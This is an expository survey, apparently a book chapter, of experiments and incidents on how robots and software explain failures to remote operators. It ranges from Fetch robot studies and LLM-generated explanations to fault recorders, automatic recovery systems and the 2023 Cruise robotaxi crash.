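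## Experiments on telling operators why a robot failed

Researchers can show the same robot failure to several groups of people and change only the message, which they can't do with a real accident like the leak at Marshall. Since 2020, a handful of experiments have made this comparison, mostly using the Fetch, a one-armed wheeled robot, and participants recruited online.

### Five messages about a kitchen robot

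Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, simulated a Fetch robot that had to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. They made it fail for six reasons with each of five objects, which gave 30 failures. Either the object was out of reach, too close to other objects, missing, or hidden, or the robot had lost track of its position or had a fault in its motor controller. Each cause had one correct remedy, which needed a person.

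Participants first watched three successful runs. In a baseline round, they saw six failures, one for each cause, without any explanation. For each, they looked at animated snapshots of the robot's actions and three views of the final scene, then picked a cause and a solution. In the main round, they did the same for twelve new failures, this time with a message that depended on their group.

| Group | Message when the object was hidden |
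|---|---|
| No explanation | None |
| Action | "Robot could not find the object" |
| Action and context | "Robot could not find the object because the object is hidden from view" |
| Action and history | The robot "finished scanning objects at its current location" but could not find the object |
| Action, context and history | As above, "because the desired object is hidden from view" |

The action message is only an alert. It would be just as true if the object were missing instead of hidden, but then somebody would have to look for the object rather than uncover it.

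Das and colleagues recruited 80 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They dropped ten who had made no mistakes in the baseline round, since the study was about novices, which left 13 to 15 people in each group. They then measured how much each person's F1 score rose between the rounds. For a given cause,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the person's answers naming that cause that were right, and R is the share of its occurrences that the person caught. Someone who answers "hidden" every time catches every hidden object, so R is 1. With six equally common causes P is only 1/6, and the score is 0.29.

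Messages with context improved diagnosis more than messages without it (p = 0.014) and more than no explanation (p = 0.0012). For solutions, the only significant advantage Das and colleagues report for context is over no explanation (p = 0.007). People who received history also improved more than those who received no explanation, at diagnosis (p = 0.003) and solutions (p = 0.006). But the overall test of history's effect on solutions was not significant (p = 0.25), so the case for including history is weaker than the case for including context.

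An earlier study by the same team, *Explainable AI for System Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2020), gives more direct evidence for including context. It compared no explanation, action messages and context messages among 45 people, and none of the messages included history. People given context chose the right solution significantly more often than either other group. Compared with no explanation, both kinds of message made people more confident that they knew which action had failed, but only context messages made finding a solution feel easier.

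The diagnosis task was close to a reading test, because a person who had just read that the object was hidden only had to pick "hidden" from a list. Choosing the solution took one more short step. Each cause had a single remedy, and participants in the 2021 study could learn the pairings from the score they saw after every failure. At the quarry, by contrast, the right recovery after a slip also depends on whether the fall broke a leg.

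Explanations seem to help remote operators most when the camera can't show why the robot failed. When the fault was inside the robot and the pictures didn't reveal it, the fullest message improved both diagnosis (p = 0.0018) and solutions (p = 0.044) compared with no message. When the pictures showed the cause, the message significantly improved only diagnosis.

### What the 89.7% measures

Researchers can write explanations by hand for failures they caused themselves, but a robot at work has to produce its own, so Das and colleagues trained a neural network to do it. Its encoder turns the names of the objects near the robot into a list of numbers that summarises the scene. The software adds the robot's speed, its distance from the target, the target's distance from other objects, and the status of each action (0 for active, 1 for completed and −1 for failed). The decoder then picks the most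 probable first word, uses it to help pick the second, and continues until the sentence ends.

In the 2020 version, the network reproduced the researchers' own sentence word for word in 89.7% of cases on runs it had not trained on. This figure measures the accuracy of the sentences, not how people performed with them. The test is strict about wording, since it counts a good paraphrase as wrong. It is also lenient, because the runs involved the same simulated home and the same six causes of failure as the training runs.

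The network's errors matter more than its average performance. It sometimes described a missing object as hidden, which would lead a helper to try the wrong remedy. In 19.6% of controller-fault cases, it described the driving as normal, so an operator would have had no reason to step in.

The 2021 version was trained on 60 kitchen runs and scored 81.81% on runs in an office not used in training. Das and colleagues had picked it as the best of ten trained networks by its score on those same office runs, so that score is probably too high. They then tested its sentences on 41 people. Compared with no explanation, the sentences clearly improved diagnosis (p = 0.00049), but the improvement in solutions narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.060). They found no significant difference between the network's sentences and hand-written ones and concluded that the two are equally effective,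 but with 12 to 15 people in a group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### A diagnosis or an instruction

In *A Tale of Two Suggestions* (2020), Banerjee, Gombolay and Chernova compared telling an operator what is wrong with telling them what to do. In the study, 200 online participants played a remote operator at a call centre. Their task was to get a Fetch robot in a mock apartment to end up beside the couch holding a cup. They chose actions one at a time from a list of 17, up to a limit of 20 choices, and watched the robot carry out each one. The instructions described this as live control, but the interface played clips from a library of 285 recordings.

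Each participant faced one of four problems. In the three simpler ones, the objects were on a different surface from the one in the robot's instructions, a jug hid the cup, or the robot's estimate of its own position was wrong, so an order to go to one place sent it to another. In all three, participants first saw a surface with no cup in sight, so they couldn't tell the cause from the picture alone. The hardest problem combined several faults.

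One group of 20 people received no help. The other nine groups received three suggested diagnoses, three recommended actions or both, with stars showing the software's confidence. For each kind of help, the suggestions were right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time, depending on the group.

Recommended actions helped people get the robot to its goal. The estimated probability of a positive effect was 97.2% for recommended actions alone and 96.2% for recommended actions with diagnoses. Diagnoses alone gave no reliable benefit. Everyone given perfect action recommendations succeeded, compared with 60% of the group given diagnoses that were 90% accurate.

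The diagnoses improved people's understanding of the fault but not their choice of what to do next. In the group with perfect diagnoses, the median participant named a correct fault 86% of the time, the best result of any group, but chose the best next action only 50% of the time, which tied for the worst.

This differs from the kitchen experiment, probably because recovery in the apartment took at least three to seven actions in the right order. A novice who knows that a jug hides the cup may still not know how to move the jug with this particular robot. Most participants used a robot no more than three times a year, and Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that experts might have benefited more from a diagnosis. But even in industry, a diagnosis does not automatically determine what the operator should do. This is the starting point of *OperAItor* (2026), a proposal for software that helps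 chemical plants recover from faults.

The effect of wrong suggestions was less clear. The software gave bad advice at the second and twelfth actions in the 90% groups, and also at the fifth and fifteenth in the 80% groups. Success was lowest in the 90% groups, which Banerjee and colleagues attribute to overtrust. People may have kept trusting software that seemed to have made only one mistake, while a second mistake three actions later may have made the 80% groups more cautious.

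The drop seemed smaller when people had diagnoses as well as actions, so Banerjee and colleagues suggest that diagnoses reduced the harm and recommend showing both. That is plausible, but their statistical model did not test whether the effect of accuracy differed between kinds of suggestion. The diagnoses also had little chance to help, because whenever a recommended action was wrong, the diagnosis beside it was wrong too, so nobody could use a correct diagnosis to catch a bad instruction.

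### Whether the operator has to understand

If good instructions work this well, perhaps the operator only needs to obey. The quarry example supports this up to a point. Suppose that software infers the cause of the fall, recommends the best recovery for it, and is right with probability *a*. When it is wrong, it picks either of the other two causes equally often. An operator who always obeys then has an expected cost of

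3.0*a* + 10.9(1 − *a*),

because following a right recommendation costs 3.0 on average and following a wrong one costs 10.9. At 90% accuracy this comes to 3.8, compared with 8.0 for the bare alert. Obedience beats sending the technician every time as long as the software is right in more than 37% of cases.

At 90% accuracy, understanding can lower the average by at most another 0.8. An operator who caught and corrected half the wrong recommendations would average 3.4. This small gain matters because the mistakes include the worst outcome. In 1.5% of all falls, an operator who always followed the recommendation would roll the robot down the bank. "Self-right" alone gives the operator nothing to check, but if the recommendation adds "because the robot slipped on concrete", they can compare that reason with a photograph that shows mud.

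If the software were always right, it could send the order directly to the robot. Some robots would still need a person to authorise the action or help carry it out, but otherwise an operator is needed only because the software is sometimes wrong. An operator who can't tell when it is wrong only adds delay. The pilots in the icing experiment had trouble telling when the display gave them a wrong command.

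*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) points out that a robot can explain its mistaken belief without giving the person any way to correct it. An operator who learns that the robot has mistaken a shadow for a wall also needs a command that makes the robot ignore the wall.

### Explaining earlier or explaining more

LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, studied whether a robot should explain a problem before it fails. Each of 186 people watched three videos of a Fetch robot trying to put a screw into a tray of parts called a caddy. The problem was that the screw bin was empty, that someone moved the bin while the robot was looking for screws, or that the caddy was out of reach. After each video, participants chose a cause from a list.

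In the baseline version, the robot said only "I could not complete my task." In the reactive version, it named the step that had failed, saying, for example, that it could not pick up a screw because it could not detect one. In the proactive version, it checked its assumptions during the task, such as whether the caddy was within reach. If one was false, it named the problem and the step that the problem would prevent.

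| What had gone wrong | Right cause, baseline | Right cause, reactive | Right cause, proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Someone had moved the bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| The caddy was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

The reactive message about the empty bin was true, since the robot hadn't detected a screw. But 52% of the people who heard it concluded that there were screws in the bin and the robot had failed to see them. Only 5% of the baseline group thought so, while 26% weren't sure what had happened. Someone who believes the robot can't see the screws will check its camera instead of refilling the bin.

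People were also more confident in their answers after the reactive message (5.7 on a seven-point scale) than after the baseline one (5.2). These averages cover all three failures and both right and wrong answers, so they don't show how confident people were when they were wrong. Still, a message that names the failed step can evidently lead people to a wrong answer when they would otherwise have been unsure.

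The proactive message did best every time, and 127 of the 186 participants preferred it, so LeMasurier and colleagues recommend proactive systems. However, the proactive message came earlier than the others and was also the only one to give the cause. The robot could have given the same cause after failing. Participants even rated the timing of the reactive message as more appropriate than the baseline's, although both came at the same point, so the content of a message seems to affect how people judge its timing. The experiment supports stating the cause, but not necessarily stating it sooner. Participants also didn't have to choose a recovery, so the experiment tested only diagnosis.

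### The transparency model

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, a widely used way to sort such messages. It maps the information in them to Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. An "agent" here is a robot or a program that acts with some independence.

| Level | What the agent communicates | A message from the quarry |
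|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and plans | "Robot tipped on the way to the north gate" |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints on it | "Fell at the edge of a bank, where self-righting is unsafe" |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how certain it is | "Will probably slide further within ten minutes" |

In these terms, Das and colleagues' action messages are at Level 1 and their context messages reach Level 2. LeMasurier and colleagues' proactive message adds a little Level 3 information because it names the step that is going to fail. The stars in the apartment study also add a little because they indicate uncertainty. A recommended action alone is a plan, which is Level 1, and under the model it should come with the reasoning and the expected result.

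Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested the model in 2016 with people who planned missions for several uncrewed vehicles. An agent recommended one of two plans and was sometimes wrong. As the display added levels, participants got better at both accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones, without taking longer or reporting more workload. The experiment is better evidence for explaining recommendations than the apartment study because it tested acceptance and rejection separately.

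The model classifies what the machine sends, which may not be what the operator understands. If an operator doesn't recognise the name of the broken part, a Level 2 message may not even tell them where to look.

### Messages for people who know different things

In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) used a browser game to test whether people could recover a robot by following written requests for help. Sixty-two people wrote the requests on the robot's behalf. Other players, who couldn't ask questions, then tried to drive the robot to a goal, connect two parts, fetch an object, or find a room and make a repair there. Some of these players saw reference information such as part labels, room names or a guide to the controls, and others did not. The game recorded whether they completed the recovery, which is a more demanding measure than choosing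 an answer from a list.

Ekpo and colleagues compared informed and uninformed players on 321 requests. Informed players succeeded with 76.9% and uninformed players with 60.1%. The gap was widest when players had to connect parts with invented names such as "Vornak". Requests that used only the names worked for 88.9% of informed players and 7.3% of uninformed ones. When the writer also described the parts by features such as colour or shape, the figures were 93.6% and 57.9%.

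The writers chose what to include, so those who added descriptions may also have been clearer in other ways, and only 19 requests used names alone. But the difference is very large, and an uninformed player could not have worked out from the game which part was a Vornak. The writers knew that their readers might lack information but often did not supply it.

Three language models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote requests for the same game. With these requests, informed players succeeded in 73.9% of trials and uninformed players in 57.5%. In all four tasks, uninformed players did somewhat better with the models' requests than with those written by people, although Ekpo and colleagues ran the two studies separately, so the players may have differed. The models also left out things that the reader needed, so uninformed players still did worse than informed ones even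 though the requests were well written.

A robot could instead keep track of what each person knows. Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, designed such a system for uses that include a hospital robot that sends alerts to nurses' phones. It stores each idea it has explained to a nurse and estimates the probability that the nurse still remembers it as

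P = e^(−λt),

where t is the time since the explanation and λ is the rate of forgetting. If λ is 0.1 per day, P falls to about 50% after a week and 5% after a month. A language model then shortens the parts of the explanation that the nurse probably knows.

The system shortened its explanations as intended, but Gebellí and colleagues tested it on simulated conversations, without nurses. The formula also assumes that the nurse understood the first explanation. If they didn't, the system will leave out information they still need.

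### Wrong explanations that sound right

A language model can write a convincing reason for a wrong diagnosis as easily as for a right one. *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* (2026) asked several models to diagnose a simulated underwater vehicle whose centre of gravity had shifted. The best model, GPT-5.5, ranked the true cause first in 75%, 70% and 43% of trials, depending on the prompt. If the software were right 43% of the time, a quarry operator who always followed its diagnosis would average 7.5, only slightly better than the 8.0 for an alert alone.

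Studies of other kinds of decisions show more clearly than studies of robot recovery how people respond to wrong explanations. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. They did not help people resist wrong advice, which participants overrode 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly found that explanations made people rely more on the software without making their decisions more accurate. People who saw only the software's prediction showed some ability to tell whether it was right, since they followed it more often when it was.

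The worst result was in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), where people without AI experience who had started with the right answer switched to a wrong suggestion 73.3% of the time when it came with a text explanation. Telling people about the robot's performance may not prevent this. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a home healthcare robot contradicted a person's memory, and participants tended to side with the robot whether it revealed a little or a lot about itself.

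Other results are more encouraging. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no difference in overreliance between types of explanation, or between having one and having none. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They got 72.5% right with a language model's explanations and 48.5% when they saw only its answers. The model alone got 60%. With explanations, people also recovered from the model's wrong answers more often than with any other kind of support, though still less than half the time.

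The LSAT result may differ because the passage contains everything a reader needs to check the argument and find the flaw. A remote operator who reads that the robot slipped on concrete can't check this without a picture or an independent reading, and has to judge the explanation by how plausible it sounds. If this explains the difference, a robot should send evidence with its explanation, preferably from a sensor the explanation wasn't based on.

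Designers can also restrict what the model writes. In *Automating Cause-Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (2026), a model wrote texts for plant operators using only the fault, the equipment and the action listed in a structured database of the plant. A review found no invented equipment or faults. The restriction prevents the model from making up causes, but the text will still mislead if the software picks the wrong database entry for the fault.

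How operators would react to any of these texts is uncertain. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) documents well-written but false accounts of what a software agent was doing. The paper acknowledges that its central assumption, that such accounts mislead operators, is untested.

### Online participants and working operators

Participants in the robot experiments differed from working operators in ways that could skew the results in either direction. Training should make a diagnosis more useful, because an experienced operator already knows which actions usually follow from it. Training should also reduce the need for plain descriptions of parts. Results may therefore differ more between messages in these studies than they would in a control room.

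Expertise may, however, make wrong explanations more dangerous. The staff in Edmonton found column separation so convincing because they had seen it many times. A Mechanical Turk worker has no usual explanation for a stuck Fetch robot, and has less to unlearn when the message is wrong. None of the robot studies had people deal with the same cause of failure for weeks and then changed it.

The tasks were also easier than remote work. Participants knew that something had failed and had only one robot to think about. In the kitchen and screw studies, the right cause was always on the list. A bad choice meant a few more clicks, whereas a remote operator may have to decide whether to risk an expensive robot based on one sentence. Researchers can test professionals on realistic faults, as work in the nuclear simulator at Halden shows. A similar test for robot operators would need to pair a correct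 diagnosis with a wrong instruction, and a wrong diagnosis with a correct instruction, which the apartment study never did.

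## Finding the cause in a robot's recordings

Most participants in those experiments read a sentence about a failure they had just seen. *Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent* (Walker, 2025) describes the harder position of a remote supervisor who arrives after the failure and usually hasn't seen what led up to it. The supervisor has to reconstruct the incident from video, audio, sensor readings and text logs. Some important facts may be missing from all of these, so the supervisor has to infer them, often while a service is waiting to restart.

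A technician can find the cause of a fault in a robot's recordings only if the robot has recorded enough. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues, 2022) describes a recorder for robots that move beds and trolleys around a hospital, whose faults a technician will often have to diagnose remotely. Like an aircraft's black box, the recorder has its own power supply. It converts data from the robot's different networks into one format and timestamps each item, so the technician can match a motor reading to a software error. Separate monitors check individual parts. For a laser scanner, one monitor checks whether the robot's computer recognises the device, and another checks whether data is arriving from it. If the computer recognises the scanner but no data arrives, the technician can suspect the software before the cable.

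### Turning a recording into an account

*I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) presents RONAR, a system that uses a language model to turn a robot's recording into a running account in plain English. The researchers tested it on Stretch, a one-armed wheeled robot that did household jobs such as carrying a dirty cup to the sink.

RONAR first selects the moments to describe. It takes a snapshot of all the data every 0.2 seconds, which gives about 1,018 snapshots in an average run. It measures how much the camera picture and the robot's position have changed since the last snapshot, and adds up the changes that are larger than average. When the total reaches a threshold, RONAR keeps that snapshot and restarts the total. It also keeps a snapshot whenever the robot starts a new step of its plan, such as picking up the cup after driving to the table.

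The software then writes three summaries of each kept snapshot. One lists nearby objects with their distances and positions, one puts the joint readings into words, and one covers the plan, including which earlier steps succeeded or failed. The language model combines these into a short narration. It also receives the earlier narrations so it doesn't repeat them. The user can choose an alert about what needs attention, a few sentences without numbers, or a full technical description.

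RONAR's selection of snapshots often misses the moment of failure. At the threshold that Wang and colleagues used, RONAR kept about 30 snapshots per run, and in 62% of cases at least one was within 1.5 seconds of the failure. Keeping only the snapshots where the plan step changed would have captured the failure in 57% of cases, with 12 snapshots per run. If RONAR misses the moment when the cup falls, a later snapshot may still show the cup on the floor, but the narration will describe the result and not the cause.

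### More data without a better diagnosis

Wang and colleagues asked 24 people to find the failure in four recordings of the cup task. Each person used four displays, with a different recording on each:

| Display | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Raw video | The view from the robot's camera |
| Video and sensors | The same video, with line plots of the joint and base readings |
| Key moments | The video, the selected snapshots and the current step of the plan |
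| Narration | Everything in the key-moments display, plus RONAR's account |

Participants typed the time they thought the robot had failed. They then saw the correct time and wrote a sentence or two explaining the failure. Three robotics experts scored the explanations. Because everyone saw the correct time first, the explanation scores don't measure how well people would explain a failure they had to find themselves.

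People found and explained failures fastest with the narration. Wang and colleagues also call it the most accurate display, but elsewhere they describe its accuracy as similar to raw video's, so the time saving is the clearer result. Adding all the sensor plots to the video did not make people more accurate.

The extra data probably contained helpful information that the participants couldn't use. In a separate test without people, RONAR located and explained failures better when it had the robot's internal readings and plan as well as the camera images. However, the plan, which the sensor plots didn't include, may account for much of that improvement.

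Attention is one likely reason. A person can't watch a video and moving plots at the same time, so each look at the plots means missing some of the video or replaying it. Comprehension is another. A plot may show that the effort in the lifting joint rose at 1 minute 8 seconds, but only someone who knows the robot can tell whether that is normal when it lifts a cup. Most participants had little or no experience with Stretch, so the plots gave them more Level 1 data without the mental model they needed to reach Level 2. Wang and colleagues didn't track where people looked, so they can't separate the two reasons.

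GPT-4o, the 2024 language model behind RONAR, also explained failures less well from raw readings than from the summaries. An experienced technician might do much better with the plots, especially when the fault is inside a motor and the video looks normal. The summaries take time to produce, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this delay is a problem on a working robot.

### Highlighting the useful parts

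In a study of a warehouse robot that used a suction gripper to take objects from packed shelves, Walker tried marking the parts of a recording that a reviewer should look at. The dataset had 378 failure labels for 192 attempts to pick up an object, about two per attempt. Failures often occurred together. For example, the gripper might press too close to an object's edge, and the object might then shift and break the seal. An engineer who noticed only the broken seal might fit a stronger pump and leave the bad aim uncorrected.

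Each recording had 23 streams of data, including video, audio, forces, vacuum levels and log messages. Software reduced them to 6,602 numbers, such as the average force while the arm was pulling back. A separate classifier for each failure label used these numbers to predict whether that failure had occurred. The classifiers were weak, with an average R² of 0.29 on attempts they had not trained on (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average). Walker was interested in weak classifiers because a reliable one would leave little for a person to review.

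To choose what to highlight, Walker used SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the numbers that went into it. Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that suction failed, and its average estimate is 0.2. If it knows only that the vacuum dropped during the lift, its estimate is 0.5. If it knows only that the force was high as the arm pulled back, the estimate is 0.3. With both facts it is 0.9. How much each fact adds depends on which comes first, so the method averages over the possible orders:

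| Order | Added by the vacuum | Added by the force |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum first | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Force first | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The average estimate and the two SHAP values add up to the prediction, 0.2 + 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.9. The same holds for any number of inputs:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁(x) + φ₂(x) + … + φ_d(x),

where f(x) is the prediction, φ₀ is the average estimate and each other φ is the contribution of one input.

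A reviewer can't use a list of 6,602 contributions, so the software adds them up by data stream and by stage of the robot's movement. If an input draws on two streams, half of its contribution goes to each. In the example, the vacuum stream and the lift stage each total 0.45, and the force stream and the pull-back stage each total 0.25. The display then highlights the two or three streams and stages with the largest totals.

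These highlights show what influenced the classifier, which may not be what caused the failure. For example, a drop in vacuum can result from a collision just before it. Walker's formula also averages contributions over many recordings. If the display used those averages, it highlighted where a type of failure usually shows up, which could be the wrong place in an unusual case.

### What reviewers did with the highlights

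Twelve people from university robotics labs and student teams labelled failures in two ten-minute sessions, one with help and one without. Four of them already knew the robot well. The help consisted of up to three suggested labels. When a participant selected one, the display highlighted the relevant streams and times and listed the readings behind the suggestion.

| Measure | Without help | With help |
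|---|---|---|
| Share of the real problems that people found | 59% | 74% |
| Share of their labels that were right | 73% | 77% |
| Correct labels per session | 8.0 | 9.9 |
| Recordings reviewed per session | About 6 | About 6 |
| Workload rating | 43.6 | 38.7 |

People found significantly more of the problems with help (p ≤ 0.009), but they spent about 100 seconds on each recording with or without it. The difference in workload was not significant. Finding more problems is useful to an engineer collecting examples of failures, but a supervisor whose robot is blocking a corridor would also want to save time.

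The experiment can't show how much the highlights contributed, because they always came with suggested labels. A label such as "bad grasp pose" could remind someone to check for a second problem even without highlights. But four participants singled out the highlighted times as valuable, which suggests that the highlights helped too.

Participants showed little sign of accepting suggestions blindly. Their labels were about as accurate with help as without it, and Walker judged their scepticism generally well calibrated. One participant found that even a wrong suggestion often led to the real problem because the two were related. People may be less likely to accept the highlights blindly than a fluent explanation, because they can check the marked seconds themselves. But the classifiers also used data that the display couldn't present, such as audio, and several participants found suggestions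 based on this hidden data hard to check.

One person preferred to work without suggestions because they might make people "lazy in the long run". A ten-minute session is too short to test that. Walker proposes showing the suggestions later in the review so that people can form their own view first.

### Robots that try to recover first

Some robots now attempt a repair before anyone looks at a recording. *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for two-armed robots that stack rings, pack pencil boxes and move mahjong tiles. Every ten seconds, a model that interprets images and text compares the current scene with the scene at the start. If the robot has stopped making progress, the model classifies the scene as intact or disturbed.

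In an intact scene, the task has stalled but nothing is out of place, so an operator takes over the arms and finishes the job. In a disturbed scene, something has to be fixed first. For example, a ring may have caught on the tip of the peg, and the model would then output a repair such as "push the stuck ring down". If the robot has learned that repair, it makes one attempt of up to 50 seconds. The model compares the result with the starting images, and if the scene is usable again, the robot restarts the task. Otherwise the robot returns to its home position and the operator makes the repair. An alert that the task had stopped would apply equally to both scenes, but an operator who tried to finish the task with a ring stuck on the peg would fail too.

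Further training on real runs raised the average success rate from 23.8% to 77.5%. The repairs raised it to 87.5%, which is eight more successes in 80 trials. On the tile-drawing task, a person took over in seven of eight runs in the first round of training and in none of seven in the fourth. Seven runs are too few to show that the robot no longer needs help, since the true takeover rate could still be as high as a third. In a later 14-minute session with four robots, people were in control 11% of the time. Liu and colleagues give examples of the model's verdicts but no error rate, so it is hard to know how often the model mistook a disturbed scene for an intact one.

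*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) contains fault records from a much larger group, 96 robots that packed phones into boxes for most of a day. Twenty-two of the robots had a total of 30 incidents.

| Where the fault began | Incidents | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Computer or network | 19 | 15 minutes |
| Robot hardware | 9 | 8 minutes (longest 72) |
| Robot not ready, for example switched off | 2 | – |

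When a robot's control program stops responding, the fleet's software can't distinguish a crash from a slowdown. It restarts the program in both cases, because an unnecessary restart loses at most one unfinished packing run. As at the quarry, an alert alone is enough when the same recovery works for every cause.

Restarting a program doesn't repair a joint or put a dropped phone back, so operators still have to do those jobs. In five incidents, something blocked recovery for 5 to 26 minutes. Robots went back to work after 23 of the 30 incidents. Three incidents were still open when the run ended at 18:30, and four robots whose host computer ran out of memory at 17:17 never returned to work.

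The paper puts the time lost to faults at 8.3 robot-hours, or 1.3% of the total. This figure covers only recorded incidents, and those four robots' incidents had apparently closed, so it may leave out some of the time they stood idle. Counting them as lost until 18:30 would add at most 4.9 robot-hours and raise the loss to about 2%. That is still small for the fleet, but a fleet average is of little use to the person who has to deal with the robots that didn't come back.

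### What is left for the person

Automatic recovery resolves the easy failures, so the failures that reach a person have a different mix of causes. Suppose the quarry robot could safely try to right itself, and that this worked after 90% of slips but never at an edge or with a broken leg. If an attempt failed, the probability that the cause was a slip would fall from 0.5 to about 0.09, and the probabilities of an edge and a broken leg would rise to about 0.55 and 0.36.

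An operator who sees only "robot tipped" will still think a slip is the most likely cause and send the technician, at a cost of 8.0. An operator who also knows that self-righting failed can work out that dragging the robot clear costs 6.9 on average. Adding "self-righting failed" to the alert saves an average of 1.1 each time, and the robot needs no new sensor to report it.

A failed repair can change the situation, so any picture from before the attempt may be out of date. For example, a robot that tried to free a jammed pencil may have pushed it further in. In Recova, the arms also return to their home position before the operator takes over, so the operator can't see how they were placed when the attempt failed. The phone-packing fleet guards against the equivalent problem in software. After a restart, the new program discards any movement command calculated for the old one, because the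 robot may no longer be in the position that the command assumed. A remote operator needs to know at least when each picture was taken and whether the robot has moved since.

A supervisor still needs the older pictures to find the original cause. At Enbridge, a shift lead looked back through the pressure records only as far as the first restart and missed the sudden drop ten hours earlier. A supervisor who opens a robot's recording at the latest alarm could make the same mistake, because the last few minutes may show only the failed repair.

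Recova's log would help an operator find the cause, since it keeps the images, the model's verdicts and their times, even for failed attempts. But Recova calls the operator by turning a light from green to red, which doesn't show whether the task has stalled, the robot has no suitable repair or a repair has just failed. The light is enough for an operator in the same room, who can look at the table. A remote operator, who may not have dealt with the robot for hours, would need the alert to include a picture from before the failure, any repair the robot tried and a current picture of the scene.

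## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped for a twentieth of a second, then drove about 20 feet with her underneath it. Its software had detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact instead of a frontal one, and selected a recovery suited to a side impact. She survived with severe injuries.

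The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and most of the evidence comes from Cruise's side. Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 employees and contractors, and Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the car's data. Cruise (2024) released both reports together, with many of Exponent's pages blacked out. Stanford CIS (2024) notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the reports' timelines and advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

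### From the first impact to the final stop

The Cruise car was waiting at a red light beside a human-driven Nissan. Both cars set off when the light turned green, as a woman was about to cross the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The times below are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk and walks across the Cruise car's lane |
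| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of the point where it hits her |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
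| 1.83 | It moves off again, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | The software detects a fault and begins another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The Nissan's driver fled. Quinn Emanuel stresses that the accident would not have happened without that driver, a claim Koopman calls "narrowly true". The Cruise car had tracked both the woman and the Nissan on paths that could meet, but its software did not account for the possibility that they might collide.

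Exponent's findings conflict on whether the Cruise car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Exponent wrote in its summary that a collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. But Exponent also calculated from stopping distances that the car would have avoided contact completely by braking 0.78 seconds before impact. The calculation deserves more weight because it is more specific and less favorable to Exponent's client. A human driver would probably have hit her too, because people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

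### How the software misread the collision

After a collision, Cruise's software either stopped the car in place or made it pull over, depending on what the car had hit, how severe the impact seemed and which side of the car the object was on. To determine the side, the software used the object's tracked position just before impact.

This time the car's body hid most of the woman from its lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light. They could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. This triggered an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the edge of the road before stopping, instead of the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered.

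Pulling over can make sense after a glancing contact, if the person is clear of the wheels and the main remaining danger is other traffic, but it is about the worst thing to do with a person under the car. The Predator crew at Nogales had made a similar mistake when they responded to a stopped engine by cutting the radio link, which would have suited a frozen console.

The software had also stopped classifying the woman as a pedestrian. Koopman describes the car as acting as if it had forgotten her, which helps to explain why it braked so late. But Exponent found that the classification error did not affect the second movement, because the collision software treated everything except motor vehicles as a possible person. To keep the car still, the software needed to detect where she was.

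Even after the wrong diagnosis, the car did not need to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot and looked for another.

Other data were inconsistent with a side impact. The anti-lock brakes activated when the wheel ran over her. The traction control came on at 3.8 seconds as her body resisted the car's motion. The wide-angle left camera showed her feet and lower legs from the impact to the final stop, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. Exponent concludes that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

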